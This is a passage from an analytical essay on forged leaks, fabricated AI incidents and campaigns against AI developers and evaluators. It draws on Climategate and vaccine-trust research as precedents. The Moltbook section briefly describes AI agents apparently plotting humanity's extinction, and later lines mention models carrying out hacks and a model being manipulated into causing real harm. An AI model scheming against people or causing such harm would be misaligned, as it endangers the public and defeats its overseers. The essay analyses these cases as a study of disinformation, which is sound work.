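The case reports also don't measure belief. OpenAI counted engagement and Johnston counted links, but neither could tell whether anyone came to trust an AI company or a safety advocate less. That would take an experiment or a survey comparing people who had seen the material with similar people who had not. The size of the audience may not indicate the harm either, since a post with a million views may change no one's opinion and an email that only one client reads may end a contract. A legislator's aide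 who half remembers a claim that safety advocates are violent may never return an evaluator's call.

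## Forged leaks and fabricated incidents

Most known campaigns against AI companies and their critics deceived people about who was speaking. A forged leak instead supplies what looks like evidence, so it can persuade people who have no reason to trust whoever posted it. A forger can invent a whole document, insert false material into a real one, or leave a real one intact and lie about what it means. Each is usually harder to refute than the one before, because more of the evidence is genuine.

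### Invented, tainted and misdescribed documents

A forger could write a memo in which an AI developer's managers agree to hide a failed safety test. The company can deny it, and outsiders can look for mistakes, such as naming a manager who had left before the memo's date. But a forger who knows the company well will make few mistakes, and the company can't easily prove that it never had such a document, because nobody outside can search all its files.

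*Tainted Leaks* (2017), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, introduced the term "tainted leak" for false information planted among genuinely stolen data. The group had investigated the theft of emails from David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Russian government. On October 7, 2016, Satter typed his password into a fake Google page. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacker group, published some of his documents.

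Several of the leaked documents showed no sign of tampering, but someone had rewritten a report about a project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the American government. Satter's original listed 14 articles from the project. The published version listed 24, and the forger had cut or changed the mentions of Radio Liberty so that the project looked like a secret campaign across many outlets. Nearly all the added articles were real. Most were about corruption around Vladimir Putin, and several featured the work of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, who now appeared to be taking foreign money. A reader who looked up the added articles would have found most of them, and might have trusted the document more as a result. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, quoted people who called the leak evidence of a CIA plot.

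Citizen Lab exposed the changes by comparing the published version with Satter's original. It had little other evidence, because CyberBerkut had posted screenshots, which lack metadata about a file's author and history. CyberBerkut had earlier published altered papers from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation, that falsely listed Navalny's foundation as a recipient. The proof in that case came partly by luck, because another site, DC Leaks, later published unaltered copies. The forgers had also made small errors, such as putting a dollar amount in a column for dates, but these alone would have proved little, since real budgets contain mistakes too.

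To refute a tainted leak, the victim usually has to confirm that the rest of the material is genuine and show someone the original. An AI developer may be unwilling to do that if the original contains trade secrets or users' conversations. A developer that is willing can refute a tainted leak more easily than a wholly invented memo, because an invented memo has no original to show.

A company can't deny the contents of a real document that others misdescribe. During the pandemic, many people presented a confidential Pfizer document as evidence that the company's Covid-19 vaccine was dangerous. The document was real and listed 42,086 reports of health problems after vaccination, including 1,223 deaths, up to February 2021, but it counted problems whatever their cause. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback had to explain how reporting systems work, why an event that follows a vaccination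 may have nothing to do with it, and that the document included a warning about incomplete information. If 100 million people with a yearly death rate of 1% get a vaccine, more than 80,000 of them will die within a month by coincidence. The calculation is simple, but most people won't do it, and the correction takes much longer to read than the one-sentence accusation.

A person can falsify a chatbot transcript by typing out a conversation that never happened, by changing one reply in a real conversation, or by cropping out the instruction that told the chatbot to play a murderous robot, which leaves only authentic text visible.

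### Fazze and the supposed vaccine leak

In May 2021 a marketing agency named Fazze offered social media stars in France and Germany money to promote what it called leaked information. The material claimed that the death rate among people given the Pfizer vaccine was almost three times that among people given AstraZeneca's. Haynes and Carmichael (2021), in *The YouTubers who blew the whistle on an anti-vax plot*, tell the story through two of the people Fazze approached, Mirko Drotschmann, who had more than 1.5 million subscribers, and Léo Grasset, who was offered €2,000. Both pretended to be interested and received instructions to hide the sponsorship and "Act like you have the passion and interest in this topic."

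Fazze presented misleading figures on vaccine deaths as a leak. The figures came from various sources and counted people who had died at some point after a vaccination. More people in the countries concerned had received Pfizer's vaccine, so more deaths after it were to be expected. If 30 million people get one vaccine, 10 million get another, and both groups die at the same rate, the first group will have three times as many deaths. To make the numbers look leaked, Fazze told influencers to link to a genuine *Le Monde* story about data stolen from the European Medicines Agency. The story didn't mention vaccine deaths, but few viewers would have read it closely enough to notice. Fazze also supplied links to supporting pages, which, according to The Irish Times' *Pfizer vaccine*, included ones on Reddit and a site named Ethical Hacker.

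The plan collapsed when Drotschmann and Grasset published the offers. At least four other influencers then revealed that they had also refused, and the supporting articles disappeared, except for the one in *Le Monde*. The journalist Daniel Laufer found two people who had apparently accepted, an Indian YouTuber and a Brazilian prankster with more than three million Instagram followers. Both deleted their videos after Laufer contacted them. DW (2021) pointed out that nobody knows how many others took the money. Haynes and Carmichael could not identify the client.

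Fazze failed because it had to show its forgery to strangers before they agreed to spread it, a risk that forgers avoid by posting directly.

### The food-delivery whistleblower

In January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a developer at a large food-delivery company accused it of cheating its drivers, including by giving each one a "desperation score". The post received tens of thousands of upvotes. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer contacted the user, who sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical document about the supposed system. Google's AI model Gemini detected an invisible watermark in the photograph that Google's image generators add to their pictures, and Newton concluded that the whole story was a hoax.

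Newton observed that a document like this would once have seemed credible because hardly anyone would take the trouble to fake 18 technical pages. Journalists can no longer treat length and detail as even weak evidence of authenticity, because a language model can produce both in minutes. The story also fitted what many people already believed about delivery companies, and many believe similar things about AI companies.

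### Moltbook and the plotting machines

Moltbook is a social media site for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and make decisions with little supervision. When it appeared in early 2026, some agents seemed to be plotting humanity's extinction, and some people wondered whether machines had overtaken us. *The Repost #09* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, reports that a human hacker had easily manipulated the site. Programming experts told the *New York Times* that much of the impressive chatter was meaningless and that the scheming echoed the science fiction in the models' training data.

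An alarming post on such a site may come from a person posing as an agent, an agent that someone told to write it, or an agent that wrote it without being asked. Only a post that an agent wrote without being asked is much evidence of how the model behaves when left alone, and even then the model may only have been imitating stories. All three kinds of post look the same to a reader, so an investigator would need the agent's instructions and a record of what it did, which the agent's owner usually has.

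Esteban Ponce de León of the DFR Lab, which studies disinformation, says the "attribution chain" breaks when a person programs an agent and readers take its posts for the machine's own behaviour. This protects the person from blame and could harm the model's developer. Someone who wanted to make a company's models look dangerous could tell an agent to threaten people and then publish the threats as spontaneous. There is no evidence that anyone used Moltbook for this purpose, and much of the alarm was probably an honest mistake.

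### The Russian false front in Latin America

Many covert campaigns reach almost nobody, but a Russian operation in Latin America described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) was an exception. Its operators used an invented identity, Mia Clark, to run the Social Research Center, an apparent think tank on relations between India and Latin America. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original work by local researchers who did not know they were working for Russians.

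Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators behind this respectable front used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of these falsehoods travelled so far that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them. The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation.

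They also staged events. In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators said some schools obeyed and sent back photographs, and that stories about the events then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media. One story drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

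The schools received the instructions on May 21, but the fraud came to light only two months later, after the Ukrainian embassy made an inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning, according to BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи в Еквадорі* (2026). A similar forgery in Ecuador told schools to hold a loyalty oath to the president and to Erik Prince, founder of the military contractor Blackwater. Some schools did, and the education minister condemned it.

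OpenAI rated the operation Category Five on the six-point Breakout Scale, the first it had reported at that level. The operators' own reports of success are unreliable, because they exaggerated to their superiors and claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. But OpenAI confirmed that the articles about the Peruvian schools had appeared. It did not firmly attribute the operation to any organisation, though it found possible links to Politology, a successor to the propaganda network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin.

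Claims about the school events are especially hard to refute because, if the operators' reports are accurate, the events took place, the photographs are real, and only the explanation of who ordered the events is false. An attacker could do the same to an AI developer by manipulating its model into causing a small, real harm and then reporting the harm as an accident. The company would find a genuine record of the harm in its own logs.

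### Why AI developers are exposed

None of these forgers tried to discredit an AI developer with an invented memo, so the cases don't show how the public would respond to such a memo. The closest case is the false story that ChatGPT had leaked users' data, which OpenAI said it found only on X. Still, it seems easier to forge evidence against AI developers than against most companies.

Anyone can forge a chat transcript by typing it out, or fake a screenshot of one by editing the web page in a browser. The company can't disprove the transcript just by asking its model the same question, because the model's answers are partly random. Suppose a model threatens the user in one of every 10,000 answers to a question, on average. If the company asks 1,000 times, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no threat. It would need to ask about 30,000 times to cut that chance to 5%, and it would have to know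 the exact question, the version of the model and any hidden instructions.

The developer has a better test because it can calculate how likely its model was to produce each word of the alleged reply. If the model would almost never have produced several of the words, the reply is probably forged. But outsiders can't run this test on a model that the company keeps on its own servers, and a careful forger can defeat it by having the real model write the threat under different instructions.

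People also can't reject a story just because it sounds absurd. Many readers would have thought the hacks by Anthropic's models and the hijacking of the German wiki were hoaxes if they had read about them a year or two earlier. Even an honest company's denial may be wrong, since Anthropic learned of those hacks only later.

A convincing rebuttal can do harm too. To prove that a model did not attack a hospital, for example, a developer might have to publish logs that contain private conversations, details of unreleased models or weaknesses in its security. If it refuses, people who already suspect a cover-up will become more suspicious.

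### How to check a leak or an incident

A developer can prepare for forged leaks by keeping signed logs. For each conversation or action, it calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the record. Each new hash also covers the one before it, so nobody can alter an old record without changing every later hash. The company signs the latest hash with a secret key and regularly deposits it with an outside body. If a transcript later appears, an inspector can look for the matching record and confirm that nobody has changed it since the deposit.

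The signature doesn't prove that the record was accurate or complete when it was signed. A company that wanted to hide an incident could leave it out of the log, so the absence of a record clears the company only if outsiders have reason to think the log is complete. Companies may also delete conversations to protect privacy. If a model's weights are public, other people can run it on their own computers, where the developer has no log.

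Some leaked emails are easier to check because many mail servers automatically sign the messages they send. Anyone with the original file and the server's public key can detect changes to the signed parts. Screenshots of emails and retyped memos don't carry this signature.

Provenance records do something similar for images and recordings. They list the device or program that made a file and any later edits, while watermarks like the one in the Uber Eats badge mark the output of AI generators. A watermark can expose a fake, but its absence means little, since a forger can use a generator that adds none. An AI edit also doesn't prove that an event never happened. Italian police shared an AI-sharpened photograph of an attack on two officers in Turin, and conspiracy theorists concluded that the officers had not been hurt. RMIT reports that the police had taken the most viral version they could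 find. Fact-checkers at Facta traced the image to a grainy still from a real video.

Forensic tests on a recording may also be inconclusive. In November 2026, police in Argentina reported that they could not confirm whose voice was on tapes at the centre of a bribery case, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Tape Test Cannot Confirm the Voice* (2026). An inconclusive result doesn't mean that a recording is fake, but a guilty person can easily claim that it does, which is one form of the liar's dividend.

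When the original contains secrets, a trusted third party can compare it with the leaked copy and publish only the verdict. Citizen Lab did something close to this when the Open Society Foundations' IT staff gave it the genuine files. An evaluator could do it for an AI developer if the developer let the evaluator choose which records to open. An evaluator who sees only what the developer selects can confirm that a quotation is false but can't rule out that a worse document exists. The method also fails if the public distrusts the evaluator, and it is slow. Citizen Lab published its findings seven months after CyberBerkut released Satter's documents.

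Journalists can work faster, and their ordinary checks would stop many forgeries. They can confirm a source's identity, ask questions that only a real employee could answer, find a second witness, and reach the supposed author of a document through a number they looked up themselves. But these checks often fail when editors are busy. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside the Russian one used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Journalists also need a comment from the company the leak concerns, but a denial can't settle whether the leak is real, because a company has the same reason to deny a true leak as a false one.

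Every stricter check also affects genuine whistleblowers, who often look like hoaxers. They want to be anonymous, may have only a photograph of a screen, and are reluctant to say how they got it. An original file would be much better evidence, but it may contain traces of who opened or received it, so a journalist who insists on one is asking the source to risk their job. Journalists who accept only signed files will be fooled by forgers less often, but will also turn away some employees who are telling the truth.

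An inspector with a legal right to see a developer's records could ease this problem. The whistleblower would only have to tell the inspector which document or incident to look for, and the inspector could request a large batch of records so that the company couldn't tell which one prompted the search. This protects the source better than publishing a file, but it works only if the company has kept the record and false tips don't use up all the inspector's time.

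## The climate precedent: stolen emails and campaigns against scientists

Checks for forgery are little help when leaked documents are genuine. In November 2009, someone stole more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia in England, and opponents of climate policy quoted them as proof that scientists had faked global warming. Critics called this Climategate. The affair is a useful precedent for AI because several inquiries checked the accusations and pollsters measured trust in scientists before and after it.

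### From tobacco to climate

The accusations fitted an older strategy, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In the 1950s, American cigarette makers faced strong evidence that smoking causes cancer. They only needed the public to think scientists still disagreed, and a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product." The companies paid for research into other causes of disease, promoted dissenting experts and called for more study before any regulation.

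Some of the same people later worked on climate. The physicist Frederick Seitz ran a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and was the founding chairman of the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed the evidence for man-made warming.

Scientists can answer doubts about a finding with more research, but doubts about their honesty are harder to answer because they weaken all of the scientists' work, past and future. More than thirteen years of climate scientists' private emails were therefore very valuable to anyone who wanted to delay climate policy.

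### Genuine emails, misleading quotations

The thief copied the files from a backup server and posted them online on November 19, less than three weeks before governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate treaty. The files made up less than 0.3% of those on the server, and four climate scientists had sent or received 1,007 of the 1,073 main emails, although an anonymous message called the files a random selection. The university had known of the breach since November 17 but had no statement ready when newspapers ran the story on November 20.

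The most quoted email was about a graph for the cover of a 1999 report by the World Meteorological Organization. Phil Jones, CRU's director, wrote that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in tree rings, which researchers use to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers. Some tree rings stopped matching measured temperatures after about 1960, and Jones had joined thermometer readings, which showed warming, to the tree-ring curve. Many people wrongly took the email to mean that the world was cooling and that Jones had concealed it.

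Scientists had discussed this mismatch openly in published papers. UK Parliament's *Climate science 'must become more transparent'* (2010) reports that a committee of MPs found the phrases colloquial and not part of a systematic attempt to mislead. The accusation was false, but there was a problem with the graph. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010), the fullest of the British inquiries, judged it misleading because Jones should have explained in the caption or text that it combined two kinds of data.

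The affair combined a reputational attack with accurate criticism. People who knew what "the decline" was and still presented it as falling temperatures were deceiving others, but critics were right that Jones had dodged requests for information.

Nobody has identified the thief. Police closed the case in July 2012, after concluding that the theft was a "sophisticated and carefully orchestrated attack" from outside and that no one at the university appeared to be involved. They found no evidence that a state or company was behind it (Infosecurity Magazine's *Police close the investigation into ClimateGate*). A former chief scientific adviser to the British government had suspected a foreign intelligence agency, according to The Independent's *Probe into leak of climate change emails is closed*. The thief probably wanted to disrupt the summit, but this is only an inference from the timing.

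### No fraud, but too little openness

Three British inquiries reported in 2010: the MPs' committee in March, a panel under the geologist Lord Oxburgh in April, and the review by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, in July. None found fraud. Russell and colleagues wrote that the scientists' "rigour and honesty as scientists are not in doubt", but also found that both the scientists and the university had consistently failed to be open.

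Critics had accused CRU of withholding or manipulating the temperature records behind its graphs. For their most convincing evidence, the reviewers downloaded records from public sources, wrote their own program in less than two days, and got nearly the same temperature trend without CRU's help. They concluded that CRU could not have hidden the data or tampered with it unnoticed, since other organisations held the same records.

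The finding on openness was just as well supported. CRU had used 4,138 weather stations for its latest temperature record but had not published an exact list of them. The university refused the first formal request for the list, made in January 2007, saying that the raw data was publicly available. But people couldn't look up the right data without knowing which stations CRU had used. The university released the list only in October, after an appeal and further prompting. Jones had written to a colleague in 2005 that if critics learned of Britain's new Freedom of Information Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone." In 2008 he asked colleagues to delete emails about a report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the act, later found apparent evidence of an offence, but the six-month limit for prosecution had passed.

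Climate sceptics rejected the inquiries. Montford's *Climategate Inquiries* argued that they were hurried and not independent enough, and that the Royal Society had let CRU suggest which papers Oxburgh's panel should read. Some of these criticisms are fair. The university commissioned two of the three inquiries, and Oxburgh said that his panel had no time to evaluate the science. Russell's reviewers did not ask anyone at CRU whether they had deleted emails to avoid an information request.

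The objection is much weaker against the temperature test, because nobody has to trust Russell to accept its result. The review later published example code of the kind it had used, so a sceptic with some programming skill could repeat the test. The inquiries were weakest where they depended on the judgement of a panel that the accused university had chosen.

The inquiries changed some minds. Soon after the story broke, the journalist George Monbiot, who accepts climate science, had called for Jones to resign. The day after Russell reported, Monbiot concluded in *Filth and Fury* (2010) that his call had on balance been wrong and that Jones should stay, "but only just". That seems about right, since Jones was honest in his science but bad at sharing it. The university began hiring staff to put more than 20 years of data in one public repository, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Time to move on’*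 (2011).

### How much trust the affair cost

The best-known survey evidence comes from Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*. They surveyed 2,164 American adults in October and November 2008 and another 1,001 around New Year 2010, about six weeks after the theft. Both samples came from the same nationally representative online panel. Between the two surveys, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and trust in scientists as a source of information about it fell 9 points to 74%.

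In the second survey, only 29% of respondents had heard of the emails, and about 25% had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference, and 5% said it had increased their trust. So about 13% of all respondents, or roughly one American adult in eight, reported losing trust because of the emails.

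Most of the loss of trust was among conservatives. Of the people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives and 9% of liberals reported less trust. An individualistic outlook predicted the loss even better than conservatism did. Leiserowitz and colleagues compare the emails to a Rorschach test, in which people's interpretations of an inkblot reveal what is already on their minds.

These figures probably overstate the effect. People are bad at knowing what changed their opinions, and someone who had never trusted climate scientists could use the question to express that distrust. The emails are also unlikely to account for the whole 9-point fall. That would require about 70% of the people who reported losing trust to have moved from trusting scientists to distrusting them. But many of them were probably distrustful already, and others may have gone from strong to moderate trust, which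 would not have affected the total.

The recession is another possible explanation for the decline. American unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to about 10% at the time of the second survey, and people who fear for their jobs worry less about the climate. News coverage of warming had also fallen far below its 2007 peak, and December 2009 was unusually cold and snowy in much of the country. Most importantly, other pollsters had found belief in global warming falling months before the emails were stolen, so the theft can't have started the decline.

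But it is less clear why a recession would make people think scientists are less truthful. Leiserowitz and colleagues also mention two polls from late 2009 that asked identical questions two weeks apart. Trust in what scientists say about the environment fell by 11% between the polls, though the economy did not change much in that time. However, different organisations ran the polls, and differences in their methods could explain part of the gap.

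A second group of surveys suggests that most people barely noticed the affair. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, found that in June 2010 about a third of Americans remembered hearing of it, and 71% of those could recall no details about the emails. Roughly one adult in ten, then, could recall any details. Only 9% said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

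The Stanford group concludes that trust "has not wavered", because 72% of Americans trusted scientists at least moderately on environmental matters in 2006 and 74% did in 2020. Trust could have fallen and recovered in the 14 years between these surveys, but a 2012 poll helps fill the gap. Legal Planet's *Attitudes toward climate change and environmental science* (2012) points out that the poll asked only about trust in what scientists say about the environment, and that the 30% of Americans who journalists said "don't trust science" trusted this information a little or not at all. About 70% therefore had at least moderate trust, which is close to the Stanford figures.

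| Date | Trust scientists on global warming (Leiserowitz and colleagues) | At least moderate trust in what scientists say about the environment (Stanford; Legal Planet for 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | – | 72% |
| Late 2008 | 83% | – |
| New Year 2010 | 74% | – |
| May 2011 | 76% | – |
| 2012 | – | About 70% |
| 2020 | – | 74% |

The two columns measure different things, so they can't be joined into one trend. Judging from both, trust probably fell moderately around 2009, but a lasting collapse is very unlikely. Even at the lowest point, far more people trusted scientists than any other source Leiserowitz and colleagues asked about, including television weather reporters (56%) and President Obama (51%).

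### The people who pass science on

Averages for the whole public may miss the most important damage. Television weather presenters are often the only people in an American newsroom with any scientific training, and many viewers learn about climate from them. In *“Climategate” Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, Maibach, Witte and Wilson (2011) surveyed members of the country's two main professional associations in January and February 2010. Of the 1,373 people on their list, 571 responded in full or in part.

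Among these presenters, 82% had heard of the affair, almost three times the share of the public. Of those who had followed it, 42% (about a third of all the presenters surveyed) said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and only 2% said it had made them more certain that it was.

Expertise did not visibly protect presenters, since those with the strictest professional certification reacted much like those with none. Politics mattered a great deal. Among presenters who had followed the story, 57% of conservatives became more certain that warming was not happening, compared with 15% of liberals. Presenters who had followed it also trusted climate scientists less than those who had not, but Maibach and colleagues point out that distrustful presenters may have been more likely to follow it. They also warn that they may have measured the effect at its peak, since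 they surveyed presenters only 6 to 10 weeks after the story broke.

An accusation that most of the public ignores can still reach the people whose job is to follow the subject. For AI, these would be technology reporters, legislators' aides and officials who read safety reports. If a third of them trusted evaluators less after a leak, a poll of the general public might not detect the change.

### Pressure on individual scientists

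CRU had about 16 staff, most of them research students and postdoctoral researchers. The university received seven formal requests for information about CRU's work from the start of 2007 to the middle of 2009, then about 60 in five days in late July. Most sought details of confidentiality agreements with other countries, and one applicant had forgotten to fill in the template, which still read "insert 5 or so countries that are different from ones already requested". Another 41 requests arrived after the theft.

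Russell and colleagues recognised this as an organised campaign that could overwhelm a small research group, but concluded that CRU had partly caused it by being unhelpful to earlier applicants. Jones thought critics would distort the data, so he refused to send it, and his refusals made them think he had something to hide. People have a legal right to request records, so even a hostile request is not in itself an attack. But sixty nearly identical requests in a week may stop a small team from doing anything else.

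After the theft, the pressure became more personal. Senator James Inhofe called on the US Justice Department to open criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Jones received threats, as did Michael Mann of Pennsylvania State University, who had also written many of the emails. Jones said in an interview that he had considered suicide several times. Virginia's attorney general demanded that the University of Virginia, where Mann had once worked, hand over documents about his research grants. The university won the case in 2012, after two years of costly litigation.

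Some scientists responded by making their work easier to check, as CRU did with its repository, while others were guarded about what they wrote. The climate scientist Judith Curry, who criticised colleagues for secrecy, had learned from an earlier records request to be careful about what to put in emails. Tom Wigley, a former director of CRU, said he could explain all the apparently incriminating messages he had looked at, but that it would take a very long time. Being careful in emails is sensible for each person, but it does harm if researchers stop telling each other frankly that a result looks weak.

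There is less evidence that the affair changed policy. The Copenhagen summit produced no binding treaty and a climate bill stalled in the US Senate, but both already faced serious obstacles, and nobody has shown that the emails made the difference. The emails did not change the US Environmental Protection Agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Virginia, Texas and several business groups petitioned the agency to reconsider the finding, partly because of the emails, but it examined every email and rejected the petitions in July 2010. The agency could judge the science for itself because it had its own experts and a large published literature to draw on.

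### How well the comparison fits AI

A regulator that received a leak about an AI developer would usually have less independent evidence to check it against than CRU's investigators had. CRU was one of several groups that calculated global temperatures, and anyone could download most of the underlying records. No outsider can recreate a developer's internal safety tests in two days from public data, because the company holds the model, the logs and the results. This could make it much harder for an honest developer to clear its name than it was for CRU, and easier for a dishonest one to survive an inquiry.

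Suspicion of AI developers is also more reasonable than suspicion of climate scientists, who mostly relied on public grants and had nothing to sell. A scientist who disproved global warming would have become famous, which undercuts the accusation that they exaggerated for research money. AI developers earn money from the products whose safety they assess, so a neutral person should start with more doubt about a company's assurances than about a university's temperature graph. For the same reason, some of the trust that a leak destroys might have been undeserved.

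Independent evaluators resemble CRU much more closely than developers do. They are often small, they have no model to sell, and their findings can be inconvenient for powerful people. CRU got some of its records from national weather services on condition that it not pass them on, and critics treated those agreements as excuses. Similarly, an evaluator's contract with a developer may prevent it from publishing the transcripts behind a finding. If someone stole its emails and found staff joking about how to word a report, the evaluator would have the same trouble explaining itself as CRU did, with less public evidence to point to.

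The political pattern of the climate case may not hold for AI. By 2009, Americans had been arguing about climate along party lines for years, and the emails mostly lowered trust among people who were already inclined to doubt the scientists. An AI scandal might lower trust among a wider range of people if fewer people have taken sides on AI. It might also have less effect, because people can't lose trust in an evaluator they have never heard of.

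Delays in an inquiry may matter more for AI than they did for climate science. Russell reported almost eight months after the theft, when the temperature record was still as useful as before. An AI developer can release several new models in that time, and an inquiry might uphold an evaluator's warning about one of them only after millions of people had used it.

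## The vaccine precedent: false claims, real deceptions and falling vaccination

The effect of lost trust on people's behavior is better documented for vaccination than for the stolen climate emails. Pollsters found that the emails changed what some people said about scientists, but nobody could show that people acted differently as a result. Parents can't test a vaccine themselves, so they have to trust the people who offer it, and health records show how many children go unvaccinated when parents lose that trust.

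### The CIA's sham vaccination drive in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children living there with that of bin Laden's dead sister, so it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive as a cover. The health workers Afridi hired did not know the drive's real purpose, and the vaccines were apparently safe. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the ruse on July 11.

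The Pakistani Taliban and other Islamist groups had long preached that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they could also point to a vaccination drive that really had served American intelligence. The Taliban stepped up their propaganda, and a June 2012 religious edict cited Afridi as proof that polio workers could be spies.

In *In Vaccines We Trust?*, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) used the revelation as a natural experiment, with survey data on 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They made two comparisons at once, because simply comparing vaccination across Pakistan before and after July 2011 would have told them little when many other things changed too.

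Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann first compared children by date of birth. Most Pakistani children who get a first dose of polio vaccine get it within three months of birth. Parents of children born after July 2011 therefore decided whether to vaccinate after the ruse became public, while parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly decided already. The second comparison was between districts. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected Taliban propaganda to reach and persuade more parents where a coalition of Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008.

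This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose vaccination rises from 50% to 52% in districts with few Islamist voters and falls from 40% to 36% in districts with many. The estimated effect is the second change minus the first, (36 − 40) − (52 − 50) = −6 percentage points. The actual study did this for every level of Islamist support with the regression

vaccinated = β × (born after July 2011 × Islamist support) + district effect + birth-month effect + age effect + other controls,

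where β is the extra change in vaccination that goes with more Islamist support.

First-dose vaccination fell by 5.8 percentage points for polio, and by 5.4 points for both measles and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, for each standard deviation of Islamist support. Average vaccination rates were 28% to 45%, so these were relative falls of 12% to 20%. The gap between districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles of Islamist support widened by 23% to 39%, or about 11 points for polio. Polio vaccination fell about 3 points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls in particular. Parents in districts with more Islamist support also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor.

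The result has held up against several objections. Vaccination does not appear to have been falling faster in Islamist districts beforehand, because the estimates for children born earlier are close to zero. It also seems unlikely that the result arose because vaccinators stayed away out of fear. Militants killed about 70 health workers in a campaign that began in July 2012, but official records show that the number of vaccination drives changed no differently in Islamist districts than elsewhere, and the study left out the tribal areas where the violence was worst. Fear is harder to rule out for measles, because children get that vaccine at nine months and some in the sample reached that age after the killings began.

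Measurement is a bigger worry. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann counted a child as vaccinated only if an interviewer saw the vaccination recorded on a card. Only 3.6% of parents said their child had not had the polio vaccine, and that share was even lower in the later survey, so the fall appears only in the cards. The cards are probably the better guide, because parents may be embarrassed to admit refusing a free vaccine and the share of families with a card changed no differently in Islamist districts than elsewhere. Still, the size of the fall is less certain than the precise estimates imply.

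Other events in Pakistan in 2011 could also have contributed to the fall in vaccination. Medical Xpress' *Islamist insurgency strongly influences where polio occurs* (2015) describes a study of many countries that found a strong link between insurgency and polio only from 2011, and suggested that counterinsurgency tactics might be the reason. Anger at the raid itself, or at American drone strikes, could have turned the same districts against anything associated with the West. I find it hard to see why that anger would have turned people against vaccines so quickly without the ruse, but the data can't rule it out.

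Even a perfect natural experiment of this kind would not measure the fall in vaccination across the whole country, because it measures only differences between districts. If parents everywhere had lost the same amount of trust, it would have shown no effect.

The evidence on disease is weaker. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, almost doubling the average. But the figures cover only four years, treat all of 2011 as coming after the revelation, and include 2014, by which time the killings and Taliban bans on vaccination had also done harm.

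Vaccination partly recovered among children born after mid-2012, possibly because vaccinators began around then to carry religious rulings in favour of vaccines and to enlist local clerics. The White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again.

### Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London teaching hospital, and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that linked the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) to autism and bowel disease. The paper described only 12 children and stated that it had not proved a link. But at a press conference, Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

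The journalist Brian Deer spent years investigating the paper. He found that it misrepresented the children's medical histories, and that a solicitor preparing a lawsuit against the vaccine's manufacturer had paid Wakefield hundreds of thousands of pounds, according to CIDRAP News' *Report says 1998 vaccine-autism study was fraud* (2011). *MMR and other controversies* (Godlee, 2010) recounts that Britain's General Medical Council judged in January 2010 that Wakefield had acted unethically and reported the study dishonestly, and that *The Lancet* retracted the paper days later. A year later the editors of the *BMJ* accused Wakefield of fraud, which he denies, in *Wakefield’s article linking MMR with autism was fraudulent* (Godlee, Smith and Marcovitch, 2011).

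If Deer is right about the lawsuit, Wakefield's scientific paper was an attack on a manufacturer's reputation. He did not need fake accounts, because a hospital and a leading journal had already vouched for it.

The press kept covering the story, most heavily in 2001 and 2002, when reporters pressed the prime minister, Tony Blair, to say whether his baby son had received MMR, and Blair declined to answer. Many reports gave Wakefield's view and the medical consensus similar space, so readers could easily think that doctors were evenly split. Most of those reporters were not attacking anyone, but they spread the claim much further than *The Lancet* could have.

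In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and did not pass 90% again until 2011–12. The scare very likely caused most of the fall. The British case has no comparison between districts like the one in Pakistan, but uptake of the other routine childhood vaccines stayed above 90% throughout, so parents had not turned against vaccination in general and clinics had not stopped working.

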